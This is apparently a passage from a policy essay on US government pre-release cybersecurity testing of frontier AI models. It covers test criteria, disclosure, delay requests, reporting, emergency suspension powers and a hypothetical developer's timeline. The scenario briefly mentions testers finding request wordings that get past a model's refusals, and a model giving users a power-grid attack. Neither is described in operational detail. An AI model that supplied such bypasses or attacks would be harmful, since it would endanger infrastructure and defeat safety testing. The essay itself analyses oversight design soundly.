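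Separation means that an export official hears of a dangerous model a day or two later. It may also make the tests less expert, since civilian testers know less than the NSA about how foreign services attack networks. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) suggests that a small group with security clearances pass on threat intelligence to improve the tests without writing them. The Federation of American Scientists would use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on developers' fees because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, so this plan does more to catch errors than to keep testers away from power.

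Next, the official should keep the test tasks secret but publish the criteria, so that nobody can invent a standard after seeing a score. De Mooy would also publish the standard of evidence and the steps the NSA director follows to reach a determination. She wants a developer to be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review. The government already has a precedent for secret tasks in the testbed NIST launched in July, which evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

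The choice of trusted partners needs public criteria too. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August and found no published rule for joining them. The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

Publishing the criteria shows adversaries roughly which abilities worry officials, and it lets a developer aim for a model that falls just short of being covered. To check whether the criteria work, testers could ask each developer to predict, before the first run, whether its model will be covered. If the predictions are no better than guesses, the criteria are too vague. Officials should also worry if they change the criteria a few days after a surprising score.

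A promise not to punish developers for refusing testing has to name the government powers they fear. No department should be able to cite a developer's decision not to take part as a reason to require an export licence, open an investigation or reject a bid. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the federal government is a significant customer for many of these developers, so a promise that left out contracts would not reassure them much.

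This safeguard probably weakens security more than any other, because a reckless developer can stay out of testing. Testers could partly make up for this by buying access on launch day, as the road-safety agency buys cars from dealers. But they would usually see the model only with its safeguards on, and attackers would get it on the same day. It is also hard to tell whether the promise is working until a developer refuses and is then treated as usual. If nobody has declined after three years, developers may find the tests useful or may be afraid to refuse.

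Small and large developers should get the same documents on the same day, and their place in the queue should depend only on when they applied. Developers of open models should be able to apply too. The Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and earlier security tests. A large company with lawyers can handle these more easily than a small one, so the testers should publish the questions and drop any that the test doesn't need.

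Testing all developers' models on equal terms makes it harder for government testing to become a privilege of the biggest companies. However, testers will spend time on models that turn out to be ordinary, though a short first screen would limit this. The terms are not equal in practice if small developers regularly wait longer than large ones between applying and the first test run.

### While the testers have the model

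Developers should receive their test results within a couple of days, with enough detail to fix any flaws the testers found. In June, Anthropic had only a verbal account of the flaw when it had to take Fable 5 offline. A developer in that position can't fix the problem or argue that officials have misunderstood it.

Some findings will be classified, and many of a developer's engineers will have no clearance. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of capability. They would set these levels before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. Sharing findings with the developer is the risky part, because a record of a successful attack is partly a set of instructions, and the developer could train its next model on it. Testers can reduce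 both risks by leaving out the layout of the test network and the exact exploits. The disclosure rule has failed if a developer first learns of a finding from the press or from a request to delay.

Testers should report each result as an estimate. For example, a report might give 7 successes in 10 runs, a 95% confidence interval of 40–89%, the token budget, whether the safeguards were on, and which defences the test network lacked. The report should also describe how the model succeeded. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final answer can miss a huge mistake along the way.

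A "fail" sounds like a decision against release, even if the tester meant it as a measurement. If the tester reports an estimate instead, the decision is left to someone who has to give reasons for it. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead only to consequences that the rules list in advance, such as more testing. Nguyen and colleagues add that results are often reported without their uncertainty, and that any new body should say that its early evaluations are provisional.

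The disadvantage is that a developer can quote the bottom of the range, and a busy official may not act on a number with so many qualifications. Officials and companies will also be tempted to shorten the result. Words such as "passed" and "approved" in their statements are an early warning of this, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has already spoken of working to "approve" Fable 5.

The waiting period should end on a fixed date without requiring anyone's consent, as De Mooy proposes. That deadline also has to apply to the trusted-partner stage, which the June order leaves open-ended.

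If testers are slow, a fixed testing period can end before they have tested a model, and the developer can then release it. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposed gate would constrain releases only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, and the same is true of a fixed period. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A government that adopts a fixed period without paying for enough testers is choosing to leave some models untested.

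The best sign of failure is a finished model that stays unreleased after the last day although nobody has asked in writing for more time. Some of these delays are innocent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needs longer to meet its own safety standards. So testers should ask the developer the reason for each delay and record the answers.

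### When officials want more time

Officials will sometimes have good reasons to want a delay. They should have to request it in writing and name the person responsible, and the programme should tell developers in its rules to ignore any other request. De Mooy wants the document to set out the evidence, the reasoning and the standard that officials applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. It should also explain how the restriction could be lifted, for example through a particular repair. She also asks for an appeal, which would be useless if it took two months to settle a two-week delay, so the reviewer needs a deadline of a few days.

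Requiring officials to make each request in a signed document prevents them from running the programme by telephone and gives a developer something to show a judge. The requirement will also discourage some justified requests, because an official who has to sign may decide that the evidence isn't strong enough. In urgent cases, an oral request could be valid for 48 hours and then lapse unless the signed document followed.

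An inspector general could check whether calls continue anyway by asking developers to log every contact with officials about a release date, then comparing those logs with the agency's file. A frightened developer might leave calls out, so matching records would be only weak evidence that the calls had stopped.

### Published counts and an expiry date

De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and for prompt public notice of any restriction. Classification could protect technical findings but not the fact that a review took place. The figures should also include each request for delay, even one that officials later withdrew, because the record would otherwise omit the most informal kind of pressure.

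There are so few frontier developers that readers could often match a line in the table to a company. Foreign intelligence services might also learn which unreleased models are worth stealing. Publishing the figures some months after each release would remove most of that risk.

Agencies can stop reporting. In 2026 the centre ended its public reports on the safety of certain models, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. That same month, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed when companies would start using the framework. De Mooy proposes requiring the agency to notify an inspector general or Congress if it misses a report, and to keep a public log of waivers and extensions. Under the proposal, the programme would end or need renewal by Congress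 if the agency kept missing reports.

A fixed expiry date is stricter than De Mooy's trigger, because it applies even if the agency reports on time. It prevents a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent just because nobody has ended it. However, the programme could expire during a crisis, or good testers could leave in its final year. Officials could avoid much of this risk by letting only their authority to request delays expire while the testing agreements continued. Congress would need evidence to decide on renewal, and the FRONTIER Act offers a useful model. It calls for annual reports from the Government Accountability Office on whether private verifiers remain independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Renewal inside a large spending bill, with no hearing on the counts, would suggest that the expiry date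 has become a formality.

### Where the reformers disagree

De Mooy would keep the government's review and add rules to govern it. Dean Ball, in his June essay for Hyperdimensional, would separate testing from regulation. National-security agencies would continue to test models and help developers defend against foreign hackers, but he thinks they are ill-suited to regulate. Private auditors, licensed by a federal agency or council, would check whether each large developer follows its own safety framework and how it governs the use of AI to build better AI.

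Ball's main reason is that private bodies can pay technical experts more than the government can and buy computing power faster. He also thinks foreign governments would trust them more than an agency that changes course with each administration. He concedes that the auditors would at first only check companies against the companies' own promises, and he expects better standards to come from experience. He discloses that he was about to start working for OpenAI and that he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that calls such auditors "independent verification organizations".

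Khan doubts that private assessment is the better choice at present. With about five frontier developers, she says, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Nguyen and colleagues worry about developers funding their own evaluators, which they compare to banks and other issuers paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In their plan, neutral funders would pay for standards, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations.

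The proposals also conflict over how free companies should be to decline. Ball suggests that the government might buy only from certified companies, or protect them from some lawsuits, and he wants companies to have strong reasons to keep their certificates even if the law doesn't require them. Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear commitments of money and access that a company can't quietly withdraw. Both ideas would strengthen oversight but make it harder for companies to refuse. However, Ball's certificate applies to the company, so a certified developer could release each model when it was ready. If a separate cyber-testing programme is to remain a measurement, certificates and contracts should not depend on taking part in it.

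LawAI notes that the draft Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a quasi-regulatory role. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the draft, says CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with help from the White House science office and security agencies. Ball praised the draft as very close to his own proposal. But a body that decides how much risk is acceptable can't also be a neutral tester, so if Congress gives CAISI that job, someone else should run the voluntary tests.

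In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the process was shown to work, taking part would become a condition of selling in the United States. Stating that requirement in advance is more honest than gradually pressuring companies to take part, and it lets them prepare. But whoever runs the voluntary stage would have a reason to declare it a success, so Congress, rather than the testers, should make participation mandatory.

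None of these safeguards works well without a stable model to test. Ball thinks model weights may one day change weekly or even continuously, and differ between users. De Mooy thinks more of the risk will come from groups of AI agents that share tools and data, a risk that testing a single model won't capture. She would eventually extend reviews to whole systems, while Ball would regulate the company. For now, developers release distinct versions, so a 30-day test is still possible.

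### An emergency power or improvisation

The hardest case for all these safeguards is a test that reveals a grave danger. Officials who have any lawful power to stop the model will face enormous pressure to use it, whatever the testing agreement promises, and they may be right to do so. A designer can plan for this by including a separate emergency power, or can leave officials to find a suitable law when the danger appears, as Lutnick did with Fable 5.

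Improvisation needs no new statute, can address dangers legislators didn't foresee, and creates no standing power for a later president to abuse. But a developer then has to treat every official with some relevant power as someone who might block it. Existing laws may also fit badly. The export order, for example, formally restricted only foreign users, although an American criminal can misuse a model too.

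Several proposals would define the power in advance.

| Power | Grounds | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter, June 2026 | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | Commerce Secretary | When the Secretary withdrew it |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | After about 45 days for a provisional order, and up to 90 for a final one, which is renewable |
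| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to over 50 people | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No limit reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Department of Homeland Security | No limit reported |

The time limits given here for the FRONTIER Act come from PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, which also reports that a company could owe up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order. The grounds for an order are imprecise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", without specifying how likely or how near the harm must be. One provisional and one final order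 could last 135 days in total, about as long as the shortest estimate of the time open models take to catch up. Once they have caught up, renewing the order would do little to keep the same ability from attackers.

The Kill Switch Act's grounds for a shutdown, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes them, keep the tests from leading to one, but they also leave officials with no special power to act when a test reveals a warning sign.

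According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic's draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. This feature matters most because without it, an emergency power would give officials one more way to stop a release instead of replacing the improvised ones.

Anthropic has an interest in limiting such powers, and its thresholds are high. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers could pay the evaluators who look for the danger. The draft forbids payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator might still hope for repeat business. Waiting for a judge could also take too long if a model is already on sale.

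A reasonable combination would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for a few days on a signed finding, without a judge's approval, but require that approval to extend the order. The finding would have to describe the harm and explain why the developer's safeguards wouldn't prevent it, so a high test score alone could never be enough. Each renewal would need fresh evidence, and no other agency could suspend the model for the same danger. Officials might still be tempted to use this power more often than an awkward export law. If they issued an order after a developer refused to join the tests, and named no specific danger, that would show they were using the power as punishment.

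This seems better than improvisation, mainly because a developer could believe that an ordinary high score wouldn't lead to a shutdown. It requires Congress to act, but until then the Commerce Secretary could publish the grounds on which the department would use export controls against a tested model, with a time limit. A later Secretary could ignore that policy, but would have to do so publicly.

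### Day 12 of 30

Alder, the hypothetical developer, gives testers its new model on 1 September. Alder plans to release the model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. A model is covered if it takes over a hardened test network in at least half of its runs. By 12 September, day 12, Alder's model has succeeded in 7 runs out of 10.

Under a programme with the safeguards, Alder receives the result on 14 September, with a range of 40–89%. The published line of 50% falls inside that range, so the testers pay about $15,000 for 90 more runs. By 19 September the model has succeeded in 66 of 100 runs. The range is now 56–75%, so the model is clearly covered. Under the published rules, this leads to a closer test of its safeguards and a two-week partner stage. The testers then find a way of wording requests that often gets past the model's refusals. They tell Alder the same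 day, and its engineers start on a fix.

On 24 September the head of testing decides she needs until 14 October to check the repair. She signs a request that describes the weakness, the evidence and the result that would end the delay. The export office doesn't receive a copy. Alder agrees to one extra week, because its engineers need the time anyway, and appeals the second week. The reviewer rules for Alder three days later. Partners get the repaired model on 8 October and the public gets it on 22 October, a week late. The next annual report lists a review of 37 days and one request for delay, which the reviewer cut in half.

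Alder could also have refused the whole request and given partners the unrepaired model on 1 October. The testers could have warned defenders, but they couldn't have stopped the launch.

In a programme without the safeguards, the same 7 successes lead to a memo describing the model as "over the threshold". The memo goes to the White House, the export office and a contracting official before Alder hears anything. On 18 September, a caller tells Alder that people are uncomfortable with an October launch. The caller doesn't mention the weakness in the model's own safeguards, which the testers have classified. Alder remembers Fable 5 and cancels its launch dates.

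The 30 days end without a response. On 6 October Alder submits an improved version, hoping it will help, and the testers start a new 30-day period. Alder gets a second call on 20 November and is told to go ahead. It releases the model to the public on 24 November, nearly six weeks late, with the weakness still in it. The delay kept the model from attackers for longer, and it would have stopped a reckless company that the first programme could not. But it also kept hospitals and banks from using the model to find flaws in their own systems, and no outsider can tell why the delay happened.

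Now suppose that on day 12 the testers find something much worse. Even with its safeguards on, the model gives an ordinary user a working attack on equipment that controls power grids, and no patch exists. Under the first programme, the head of testing signs an emergency referral that evening. If Alder won't wait voluntarily, the Secretary issues a short order the next day, and a judge decides within the week whether the order should continue until the manufacturer has a patch. Other developers can read the grounds for the order and see that an ordinary high score wouldn't meet them.

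Under the second programme, officials turn to export law again. Alder can now verify its customers' citizenship, so it could lawfully keep the October date for Americans, and any American customer could use the attack.
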